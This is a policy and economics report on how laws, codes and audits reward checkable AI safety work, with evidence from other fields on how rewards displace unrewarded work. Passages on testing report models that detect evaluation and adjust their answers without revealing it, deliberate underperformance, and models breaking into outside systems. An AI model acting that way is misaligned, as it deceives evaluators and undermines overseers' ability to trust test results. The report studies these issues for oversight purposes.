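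According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois penalises much the same failures as California, with the same maximum for a first violation but up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that faithfully follows its framework commits none of these failures, even if the framework overlooks the main danger.

Illinois may oversee hard-to-check work more effectively through employees than through auditors. It requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for internal reports, update the reporting employee monthly, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary. A colleague who sat in the meetings can often tell whether a threat model was thoughtful, even when an auditor reading the finished document can't.

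### What the European code and the White House accord require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is an optional way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models by demanding information, gaining access to a model or ordering its recall (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for models that could do the widest harm.

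Some of the chapter's commitments are about whether something has been done. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory gives the EU's AI Office a report on the risks it has identified, analysed and reduced. It also allocates responsibility for overseeing those risks and reports serious incidents quickly, within two days if the model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory reassesses its framework at least every 12 months.

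But the code demands more about the quality of safety work than the two state laws do. A signatory must be able to show why the remaining risks are acceptable, according to the law firm Kennedys' guide *Transparency, copyright, security*, whereas California requires only a description of how the company decides. The chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) recognises that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

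The code also sets a standard for how hard testers must try. Its third appendix, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires methods that minimise the chance of missing an ability and that match what a likely attacker could do. A company that expects hackers with good tools to misuse its model therefore can't test it with only a few plain prompts. The institute compared eight developers on this point and found practices in their reports such as flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in hacking tests, and biological and chemical weapons tests that score the model over five attempts at a task. An outsider can read these reports but can't easily tell whether a determined attacker would have got further.

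"State of the art" is defined by comparison with other companies and researchers, so it gives little protection against a danger they have all overlooked. An exemption also weakens the code. Signatories must have independent outside evaluators test their models, but, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can avoid this if it cannot find a qualified evaluator or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. It shows this partly through comparable scores on standard tests. A company can therefore use checkable test scores to avoid an outside evaluation that might have found something the scores missed.

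The White House accord is much shorter, and its promises of controls, auditors and a board committee mostly concern whether these exist. The controls must be "robust", but the accord doesn't define the word. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, though the companies are to meet regularly to set standards. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces wording in which the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so the company's own intention is the standard for the audit.

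One commitment in the accord concerns results and requires each company to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Outsiders can find out that a company has broken this commitment, at least when the victim notices or the company discloses it. Anthropic has reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A year without reported break-ins would be weaker evidence, because it could result from either good controls or undetected intrusions.

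### How far an auditor can see at each level of access

Some hard-to-check work becomes checkable if the auditor has more access and a larger budget. Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | What becomes checkable | What can still escape |
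|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through its ordinary interface, with some safety filters switched off; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
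| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's inner workings; unredacted safety documents; decision and computing records; staff across several departments | Whether the company ran its tests as described, reported them fairly and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; any process, decision or relevant staff member | Major decisions as the company makes them; most corner-cutting and concealment | Very sophisticated deception; weaknesses that the whole industry shares |
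| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The release decision shows how the levels differ. At AAL-1 the auditor learns who reports to whom and largely takes the company's word for how it reached the decision. At AAL-2 the auditor reads the checklists and records of escalated concerns, and asks staff how decisions happen in practice. The auditor could then discover that someone filled in a checklist after the release date was fixed. At AAL-3 the auditor follows the decision while the company is making it. After several years of this, an auditor could judge far better than the public whether a release was wise, but that judgment would still be an opinion.

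Elicitation becomes easier to judge at AAL-2, where auditors make their own extended attempts to draw out dangerous abilities and look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They also verify most or all of the company's safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough, so they can properly test the threat model behind it. Security is partly checkable at AAL-2, where auditors can detect basic failures, and AAL-3 auditors verify all the important protocols.

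An AAL-2 auditor could use the records it receives to see how much computing power a company gives to exploratory risk research, and could use interviews to learn how many people work on it. The auditor could therefore tell if the company was neglecting this research. Whether well-resourced researchers were looking in sensible places would still be a matter of expertise and taste, which no audit level settles.

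The levels mostly measure how well an audit could withstand error and deception by the company, but a threat model can be honest and still be wrong. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques (methods for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria instead of only confirming results on the company's, which would bring some judgment of quality into an audit at any level.

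Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-year, and the two higher levels were not yet feasible. Deeper audits also use more of the company's own capacity.

It is unclear where an Illinois audit will fall on this scale. The Act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" but doesn't mention interviews or access to the models, which may be a serious gap. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

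### What tests cannot yet establish

Even with good access, evaluators doubt how much a test result proves. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, adds that the problem grows as evaluators move from one model to a whole system and then to several systems acting together, because each step introduces more sources of variation. A score can therefore be accurate and easy for an outsider to confirm but support only a narrow conclusion.

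A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that evaluators are losing the ability to assess how models behave when the models believe nobody is watching. In an experiment described by Krywko, the independent laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer ones no longer do, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may find no sign that the user's apparent identity affected the answer.

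Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, is less gloomy. He told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Even Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. Tests can therefore support conclusions about particular questions that researchers have studied in several ways, but they are much weaker evidence that a system is safe in general.

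Lack of time further weakens outside evaluations. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release and narrowed its assessment to fit, but then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research says that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Evaluators placed inside a company might have longer. A standard list of questions is easier to finish in a short time than a patient attempt to draw out a hidden ability, so a rushed evaluation probably loses more of the hard-to-check work than of the checkable work, though its report may look much the same.

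Chiodo suggests that auditors find ways to sample what a model does when it does not detect that they are watching. This would avoid some of the problems of artificial tests, and an outsider could confirm that the sampling took place. Steinhardt is not convinced that having people read random samples of a model's activity would be enough, because the samples would not let them anticipate new problems.

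## When does rewarding checkable safety work do more good than harm?

Whether rewarding checkable work makes a developer safer depends mainly on what its staff stop doing to earn the reward. The teacher in the two-task example divides effort between two kinds of work that the school district wants, but an AI developer also builds and sells products. If the people who write safety reports would otherwise have worked on a product, the reports may take little or no time away from hard-to-check safety work.

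### Where the new effort comes from

The following example is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. A company has 12 units of staff effort to divide among product work (p), hard-to-check safety work (u) and checkable safety work (c). The company gains less from each further unit of the same kind of work. The gain from another unit is 10 − p for product work, 6 − u for hard-to-check safety work and 2 + a − c for checkable safety work, where a is the outside reward. These private gains include money, reputation and staff satisfaction, but not the benefit to the public.

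The company does best when the last unit of each kind brings the same gain, because otherwise it could profit by moving a unit.

| Situation | Product | Hard-to-check safety | Checkable safety | Gain from the last unit of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Reward of 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward of 6, product work fixed at 8 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

When staff can move freely between product and safety work, two of the four new checkable units come from product work and two from hard-to-check safety work. Safety as a whole gains if a checkable unit is worth more than half as much to the public as a hard-to-check one. When the amount of product work is fixed, each new checkable unit replaces a hard-to-check one, so safety gains only if the checkable unit is worth more. The same reward then produces less checkable work and displaces more hard-to-check work.

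Those thresholds are based only on safety, but moving people away from the work management would have chosen also reduces the company's total private gain. Excluding the reward itself, that gain falls from 64 to 52 in the first case and from 64 to 55 in the second. To make up for this loss as well, a checkable unit has to be worth 3 more than the safety comparison alone requires. A regulator who thinks companies are developing AI too fast might ignore the loss, or even count the lost product work as a benefit.

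Holmström and Milgrom analyze a similar situation, in which employees do personal business, such as private phone calls, on company time. In the case of AI safety, the public is like the employer, and product work is like the developer's personal business. In their model, an employee spends time on personal business until another hour of it is worth no more than the reward for an hour of the employer's work. A stronger reward therefore draws time away from personal business, so the employer can restrict it less. They conclude that an employer should allow a salesperson on commission more personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage.

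They also point out that an employer can forbid a private task, so that the worker gives up less by doing the employer's task. In the illustration, if a rule caps product work at 6 and there is no reward, the company chooses 5 units of hard-to-check safety work and 1 unit of checkable safety work, so both increase. However, their model has only one task for the employer, so it does not cover competition between two kinds of safety work.

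Which row of the table is closer to reality depends on who does the checkable work. Keeping logs, tightening security settings and publishing documents mostly take engineers, lawyers and technical writers, whom a company can move from product teams. Testing for dangerous abilities and writing a serious risk assessment take people who understand how models fail, and those people would otherwise do much of the hard-to-check work. Karnofsky's warning that safety-minded staff may end up doing the work that safety policies create suggests that product work is effectively fixed for these tasks, so the time for them comes out of other safety work. A single law can require both kinds of task, so one clause may displace a lot of research and another almost none.

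### Whether the developer would do the hard-to-check work anyway

The model's case for weak rewards assumes that the agent would do some valuable hard-to-check work without a reward. If the company in the illustration gained nothing from even the first unit of hard-to-check safety work, it would choose 10 units of product work, none of hard-to-check safety work and 2 of checkable safety work. A reward of 6 would reduce product work to 7 units and raise checkable safety work to 5, leaving hard-to-check safety work at zero. Because the new checkable work would replace only product work, the public would gain as long as the checkable work had any value to them.

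Commercial pressure can have the same effect on a company that values safety as much as before. If the gain from product work rises from 10 − p to 18 − p, the original company puts all 12 units into products. A reward of 6 then adds one unit of checkable work and displaces no hard-to-check work. Intense competition between developers therefore strengthens the case for rewarding checkable work, because it leaves less voluntary safety work to lose.

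Economic models give some reason to doubt that developers do enough safety work on their own. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies a company that provides a general model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The provider gains from making the model safer even if accidents never hurt its reputation, because the agencies lose less money to accidents and will pay more for access. But because the two sides bargain over the fee, the provider does not receive the full value of its investment, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

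Tsoy's analysis covers everyday failures such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. Developers probably have a weaker commercial motive to address those risks, because customers are less able to notice when the work hasn't been done. A travel agency will notice when its chatbot misstates the terms for cancelling a booking, but it cannot tell whether the developer looked for unfamiliar dangers.

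*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) lists several reasons besides money why people do work that no employer rewards, including a wish to do the right thing, fear of stigma, an executive's concern for his legacy and the risk of personal legal liability. Some of these plausibly operate at AI companies, probably more strongly at some than at others, but a law applies to every company alike. If an industry consisted of the original company and the one that gains nothing from hard-to-check work, a reward of 6 would add 7 units of checkable work and remove 2 of hard-to-check work. That is a better trade-off than the original company produces alone, although that company accounts for all of the lost hard-to-check work.

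A company that does not care about safety has no safety research for rewards to displace, but it also has every reason to do the checkable work in form only, so that work may be worth very little. The argument for rewarding such a company is therefore strongest for tasks whose quality an outsider can test directly, such as security controls, and weakest for documents.

### Whether writing things down helps judgment

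For some tasks, preparing checkable evidence plausibly makes hard-to-check work easier. A researcher who has to set out a threat model step by step may discover that one step makes no sense. If a team keeps careful records of how it tried to draw out a model's dangerous ability, the next team can avoid repeating those attempts. A reliable set of routine tests makes an odd result easier to recognise.

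However, a researcher writing for an auditor or a court has reason to leave out hunches and doubts, which are often the most useful part of a note to a colleague. A deadline can also force a team to settle a question it would have preferred to leave open. Much depends on whether the team would have written the document anyway. Showing an auditor an existing internal memo takes hardly any extra time, whereas writing a separate report in the auditor's format takes longer and adds little to the researchers' own understanding.

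The benefit also has to be large when staff time is limited. In the illustration with free movement of staff, the reward cuts hard-to-check work from 4 units to 2. If the company keeps this division, the writing would have to make each remaining unit twice as productive to achieve as much hard-to-check safety as before. A smaller improvement would offset only part of the loss. Companies such as Anthropic, whose staff have written safety reports, are best placed to say how large the improvement is.

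### Whether the company can hire specialists quickly

The company in the illustration has a fixed staff of 12 units. Suppose instead that it can recruit 3 more units once the last unit of effort is worth 3 to it, up from 2. With a reward of 6, it then chooses 7 units of product work, 3 of hard-to-check safety work and 5 of checkable safety work. Three of the five checkable units come from new staff, and only one comes out of hard-to-check work. For the reward to do more good than harm, a checkable unit now needs to be worth only a fifth of a hard-to-check one. If the company could hire without limit at a cost of 2 per unit, a reward of 6 would not displace any other work.

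Advance notice helps because a company can hire before a duty begins. Illinois, for example, allowed about eighteen months between enacting its law and requiring the first annual audits. But specialists have to spend time interviewing candidates and training new hires, so a duty that begins quickly could displace a good deal of research at first and much less a year or two later.

Frontier developers often recruit evaluators from one another, and the company that loses one has to replace her or take somebody off other work. The total supply of evaluators grows only when people enter the field from universities, security firms or other occupations. A rule that applies to every developer at once will make them all look for the same people, so it could affect research more than a single company's experience would suggest.

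### How competition for talent strengthens rewards for measurable work

Competition for specialists can also change how they are paid. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, each worker divides effort between a measured task, such as sales, and an unmeasured one, such as avoiding excessive risk or helping colleagues. The tasks are substitutes, and workers do the unmeasured one only because they want to. Workers differ in their talent for the measured task, and employers cannot tell who is more talented.

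An example with invented numbers, based on the simplest version of the model, shows why hidden talent matters. A unit of measured output and a unit of unmeasured effort are each worth 12 to an employer. Effort costs the same as in the two-task example with substitutes (g = 0.5), but researchers get satisfaction, worth 6 a unit, only from the unmeasured task. For the same effort, a talented researcher produces 2 more units of measured output than an ordinary one. The best bonus is 6 for each measured unit, and every researcher responds by putting 4 units of effort into each task.

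If employers could recognise talent, competition would affect only salaries. An ordinary researcher would get a salary of 72 and a talented one 84, both with a bonus of 6. Because employers cannot recognise talent, ordinary researchers would claim to be talented and take the 84. Employers therefore offer the talented a package that ordinary researchers have no reason to choose, with a salary of 54 and a bonus of 9. A talented researcher prefers this to the ordinary package because she also earns the larger bonus on her 2 extra units. But with a bonus of 9, she puts 8 units of effort into the measured task and only 2 into the unmeasured one.

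Bénabou and Tirole prove that competing employers will settle on this kind of arrangement if ordinary workers are common enough, which means at least two-thirds of the workforce in the example. Each talented researcher then produces 6 less in joint surplus than she would with a bonus of 6. If a third of researchers are talented, the average loss is 2 per researcher. An employer without rivals would instead set the ordinary researchers' bonus too low, cutting it to 5.25 to avoid overpaying the talented, at an average loss of 0.25. In the general model, joint surplus is highest at an intermediate degree of competition.

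This limits how far a board can follow Holmström and Milgrom's advice to weaken rewards for measurable work, because a company that did so alone could lose its most productive staff to rivals. Bénabou and Tirole quote Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, who gave much the same explanation for the bank's pay to the American inquiry into the financial crisis. They also cite research on two episodes of deregulation in American banking, after which variable pay rose and fixed pay fell. The research supports their account of how competition changes pay, but it doesn't measure how much unrewarded work the bankers then neglected.

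Bénabou and Tirole's result may not carry over to safety teams. They find that competition between employers is beneficial or neutral when workers are equally productive but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured task, and recruits to a safety team may differ mainly in this way. Talent is also easier to see in a field where researchers publish papers and code, although Bénabou and Tirole argue that rival employers often cannot interpret such signals well and that the abilities a job requires change over a career.

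An outside reward for checkable safety work can help or harm, depending on what employers already reward. If companies mostly reward researchers for better products and higher scores on capability tests, competition pulls effort away from both checkable and uncheckable safety work, and the outside reward partly corrects this. If employers instead compete for evaluators and judge them by the number of evaluations they complete, competition already favors checkable work, and the outside reward adds to the distortion.

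### How a weak standard can lower safety by another route

Rewarding or requiring safety can backfire even when outsiders can measure it perfectly. Laufer and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and makes it safer, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and may make it safer still. The companies share the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety improvement it makes.

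In the simplest case, the revenue equals the final safety level, each company's cost is the square of its improvement, and the two split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the developer raises safety from 0 to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires only the specialist to reach at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing, because the specialist still profits from reaching 0.49 alone. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the final safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.49. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, the companies also bargain over the split. The developer then cuts its investment only slightly and takes most of the revenue, but the final level is again 0.49.

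This loss of safety occurs because one company relies on a legal duty that binds another, and it has nothing to do with hard-to-check work. The standard cannot lower safety if it is at least as high as the level the companies would have reached without regulation. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25, because each can count on the other to do its part. But when rewards for checkable work displace hard-to-check work, a stronger reward adds to the loss. A regulator who saw safety fall after introducing a rule would need to know the cause before deciding whether to make the rule stricter.

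Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect. In his model, a minimum safety level increases investment whether it applies to the provider or to the businesses that use the provider's AI, although a strict minimum reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market. He attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their treatment of competition and bargaining. The effect may therefore depend on modelling choices that nobody has yet tested against real companies.

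It is also less of a concern for the laws in California and Illinois and for the safety chapter of the European code, because these put their main duties on the developers of general models. A developer cannot easily respond by leaving the work to its customers, but it can still move its own staff from research to reports.

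## What have studies in other fields found?

Factories, schools, nursing homes and clinics have all rewarded part of a job, and economists have sometimes been able to measure the rest of it too. Researchers who measure only the rewarded part may see it improve, but they cannot tell whether the rest got worse. A decline in the unrewarded work counts as displacement only if it would not have happened without the reward, so researchers compare people who get the reward with similar people who don't, or the same people with and without it. The unrewarded work got worse in some of these studies, hardly changed in others, and improved in a few.

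### Where the unrewarded work got worse

The experiment closest to the model, reported in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015), involved 126 workers at five clock and electronics companies in Fujian, China, between 2009 and 2012. The workers did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices or wedging components into clock modules. Managers recorded how many units each worker finished. They inspected at most 5 per cent of the products for quality and kept no record of who had made which one, so workers risked little by being careless. For the experiment, the researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and traced each defect to the worker responsible.

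A session usually lasted three days. On the first day the workers worked as usual. On the second, half received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and the other half a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. On the third day the two groups swapped. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonuses added about 40 per cent to base pay.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by about 16 per cent and the defect rate by about 72 per cent. The letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over the first day, and defects did not change significantly when the researchers compared each worker with her own earlier record. Workers could therefore work somewhat faster without making more mistakes, and the bonus probably led them to take less care.

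The size of the effect on quality is less certain than its direction. Workers made 1.2 per cent of all possible mistakes after the encouraging letter and 1.6 per cent under the bonus, a rise of only a third. This simple difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The larger figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records showed no defects, so the researchers had to add a tiny number to each rate before taking logarithms. They report that the result does not depend on the number they chose.

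Defects were rare even under the bonus, and Hong and colleagues calculate that output rose after subtracting the faulty work. The bonus did displace some unrewarded work, but the factory owners gained more from the rewarded work than they lost, at least if a faulty clock costs them no more than the clock is worth.

The effect also depended on how the workers were normally paid. At the three companies that paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29 per cent and defects by 97 per cent. At the other two, which paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4 per cent and the defect rate did not change significantly. The published version by Hong and colleagues (2018) also finds a significant loss of quality only among workers on a fixed wage. The companies chose their own pay systems, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways, although managers told the researchers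 that they did not expect any fundamental difference.

In the model that Hong and colleagues test, a worker who earns a piece rate has already shifted effort from quality to quantity, so a further bonus changes her behavior less. They suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could. A study that adds a new reward to an old one can therefore find no further shift away from quality, even if the old reward caused a large one. Such a result doesn't show that piece rates protect quality.

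Nursing homes in the United States provide evidence about organisations rather than individual workers. The Nursing Home Quality Initiative, a government policy, published homes' scores on some measures of care but not others. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores on the published measures improved after the policy began, while scores on the unpublished ones got worse. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut spending or staff that affect quality, so they more likely divided much the same resources differently. The policy included no bonus for good scores, but families choosing a home became more responsive to changes in the published measures, which gave homes a commercial reason to improve them.

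Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* found that nonprofit nursing homes responded to disclosure as much as commercial ones did, even though they have no owners to enrich. At both kinds of home, quality rose on the disclosed measures and fell on the less disclosed ones. Government inspectors recorded fewer deficiencies at nonprofit homes, so these homes may well have provided better care overall.

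The main doubt about nursing-home scores is their accuracy, because homes report some of the data themselves. *Under pressure* (2019), a study of reputation and ratings in the industry, found no direct evidence of false reporting but treats it as a strong possibility. Inflated reports could explain part of the rise in published scores, but they less easily explain the fall in unpublished ones, since no home had a reason to make its own record look worse.

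An inspection can also shift effort from one week to another. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender examined a central quality inspection of American nursing homes. Around the inspection, homes brought in more and better-qualified staff, admitted fewer new residents and temporarily discharged more of the existing ones. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did. An inspector's rating is therefore probably a poor measure of the care that residents get in an ordinary month, but it still helped to predict which homes were better than others.

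### Where the unrewarded work held steady or improved

In 2006 the Chinese central government began to judge local officials partly on river pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand. According to the American Economic Association, this is a good proxy for the amount of organic matter in the water. Officials had previously had little reason to clean up rivers near a provincial border, because the dirty water flowed into the next province. Kahn, Li and Zhao (2015), in *Water Pollution Progress at Borders*, found that chemical oxygen demand fell at these borders. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in places strongly affected by a policy with the change in places less affected by it.

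Heavy metals, which the government had not targeted, did not fall. *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders* (2013), an earlier version by Kahn and colleagues, reports that the other indicators of water quality did not improve. This is evidence of narrow effort but not of displacement, which would require the untargeted pollution to get worse. If officials had closed factories indiscriminately, or taken a new interest in clean water generally, heavy metals would probably have fallen too. They seem to have worked on what counted towards promotion and left the rest roughly as it was.

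Two randomised trials, in Kenya and India, tested the original worry about teachers. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer studied a Kenyan programme that rewarded teachers in rural primary schools for their students' exam scores and penalised them when students missed the exams. The researchers randomly chose 50 schools to run it and 50 for comparison. Students in the programme did better on the exams that counted towards the reward but no better on unrelated exams. More students sat the rewarded exams, but no fewer dropped out of school.

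The teachers' behaviour explains most of this. They came to school no more often, assigned no more homework and, according to *Teacher Incentives*, an earlier working paper on the trial, taught in the same way as before. They added exam preparation sessions outside normal class hours, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* reports. The gains disappeared after the programme ended, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research digest also titled *Teacher Incentives*. The reward produced very little learning, but it did not visibly reduce other teaching either.

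The Indian trial, reported in Muralidharan and Sundararaman's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), went much better. It took place in government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh and covered 500 schools and about 55,000 students, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Some schools offered bonuses to individual teachers and others to the whole staff. Another group of schools received an extra teacher, a fourth received a grant, and the rest served as a comparison. The bonus depended on how much students improved on independently run tests and averaged only 3 per cent of a teacher's annual pay (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011).

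After two years, students in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.17 higher in language than students in the comparison schools. The maths gain would move an average student ahead of about 60 per cent of the comparison group. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no evidence of adverse consequences, and students also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. PDEL's *Teacher Performance Pay*, a summary from a research laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, reports no evidence of gaming and the same drop-out in both groups, so teachers did not raise their averages by losing weak students. A longer follow-up, Muralidharan's *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), found gains of 0.54 standard deviations in maths and 0.35 in language for students who had spent all five primary years under the individual bonuses.

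Neither trial contradicts the theory. Teaching a child to read and count makes it easier to teach her science, so the Indian teachers' tasks were probably complements, in which case the model predicts gains in both. The trials also did not test American critics' fear about creativity. Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2012) point out that most teaching in many developing countries is by rote, so a reward for test scores has little creative teaching to displace.

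The evidence from American doctors is more ambiguous. Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal (2010), in *Can you get what you pay for?*, used quarterly reports by PacifiCare, a large health insurer, on the medical groups that treated its members. In 2002 PacifiCare announced bonuses for Californian groups that reached a target on any of five measures, such as the share of women who had a recent test for cervical cancer. A year later six insurers, including PacifiCare, began a joint scheme with bonuses about ten times as large for the average group. The researchers compared the Californian groups with groups in Oregon and Washington, which reported the same measures to PacifiCare but received no bonuses.

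PacifiCare's small bonuses had little effect on the measures they rewarded. Under a larger scheme, in which six insurers paid out more than $122 million in 2004, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6 in the second, relative to comparison groups. The other rewarded measures did not improve consistently.

Some of the care that insurers rewarded little or not at all got worse. Screening for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, earned no bonus at first, and by the first year of the larger scheme it had fallen about 5 points behind the comparison groups. After the insurers began rewarding it in 2004, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 1.6 points. Appropriate antibiotic use, which no insurer rewarded, fell by about 4 points. Appropriate prescribing of asthma drugs also fell in California, by about 8 points relative to its earlier trend,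 even though all six insurers paid for it.

Mullen and colleagues suggest an explanation for this result. Medical groups could improve most of the well-paid measures by finding the right patients and booking them in. The measures that fell depended mostly on what doctors prescribed, and the schemes as a whole gave less weight to prescribing. Groups may therefore have focused on scheduling and given prescribing less attention, even where a particular prescription carried a bonus.

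The evidence for this is thin. Only five comparison groups reported on the appropriate use of antibiotics and seven on asthma drugs. Asthma prescriptions fell by about 2 points relative to those seven groups, and the difference was not statistically significant. The insurers also did not choose at random where to offer bonuses. Mullen and colleagues conclude that the schemes brought neither a major improvement in care nor a notable disruption. They add that researchers can study only some of the possible side effects, because much of the quality of medical care cannot be observed.

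British general practitioners responded differently to much larger payments under a scheme that the National Health Service introduced in 2004. The average practice earned bonuses of $133,200. Mullen and colleagues cite a study that found care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than expected from earlier trends, with rewarded and unrewarded measures improving by about the same amount. The study had no comparison group outside the scheme.

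The result that fits the basic model least well comes from *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al‐Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), which combines theory with experiments. Workers on a piece rate produced higher-quality work than workers on a flat wage, although the contract rewarded only quantity. The explanation is that workers do not know how well an employer can check their work. An employer who offers a piece rate appears to be good at monitoring, so workers take more care in case quality is being checked too. If so, a reward for quantity can improve quality as long as workers believe their employer may be checking it.

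Hong and colleagues list several other experiments in which quality stayed the same or improved. In one, workers on a high piece rate seem to have responded to the employer's generosity with better work. In another, a high flat wage improved the quality of data entry without changing the quantity. They caution that some of these studies used temporary or irregular workers, who might behave differently in a permanent job.

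The table sets the main results side by side.

| Study | Reward | Rewarded work | Unrewarded work | Who could see the unrewarded work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, workers on hourly wages | Bonus of about 40% of pay | Output up 29% | Defects up 97% | Almost nobody |
| Hong and colleagues, workers on piece rates | The same | Output up 3.7% | No significant change | Almost nobody |
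| Lu, nursing homes | Publication of some scores | Improved | Got worse | Not the families choosing a home |
| Kahn and colleagues, Chinese officials | Promotion | Targeted pollution fell at borders | Heavy metals did not fall | Monitored, but irrelevant to promotion |
| Glewwe and colleagues, Kenyan teachers | Rewards for exam scores | Rewarded scores rose, then faded | Other exams, attendance and homework unchanged | Schools could see attendance and other exam results |
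| Muralidharan and Sundararaman, Indian teachers | Bonus of about 3% of pay | Up 0.27 (maths) and 0.17 (language) standard deviations | No harm found; other subjects improved | Testers examined other subjects too |
| Mullen and colleagues, US medical groups | Bonuses from insurers | Cervical screening up 3.5–6 points, little else | Mixed; some measures fell by 4–5 points | The insurer published the scores |
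| Al‐Ubaydli and colleagues, hired workers | Piece rate instead of a flat wage | Quantity earned more pay | Quality was higher | Workers suspected that the employer could |

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can isolate a cause. The clearest evidence comes from comparing settings that differ in only one respect.

Two of these concern whether anyone can trace poor work to the person who did it. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List at one of the same Chinese factories, managers could observe the quality of the work, and the workers did not trade quality for quantity. Hong and colleagues also describe a study in which the *Journal of Public Economics* paid referees, the academics who judge its papers, to submit their reports before a deadline. The reports arrived much sooner. The referees' recommendations to the editor,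 who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

Whether unrewarded work suffers seems to depend on whether someone who can affect the agent's prospects looks at it and reacts to it. In California, quality scores fell even though PacifiCare published them. Families choosing a nursing home did not see the unpublished scores. The government had data on heavy metals in Chinese rivers, but officials' superiors did not count heavy metals when judging them.

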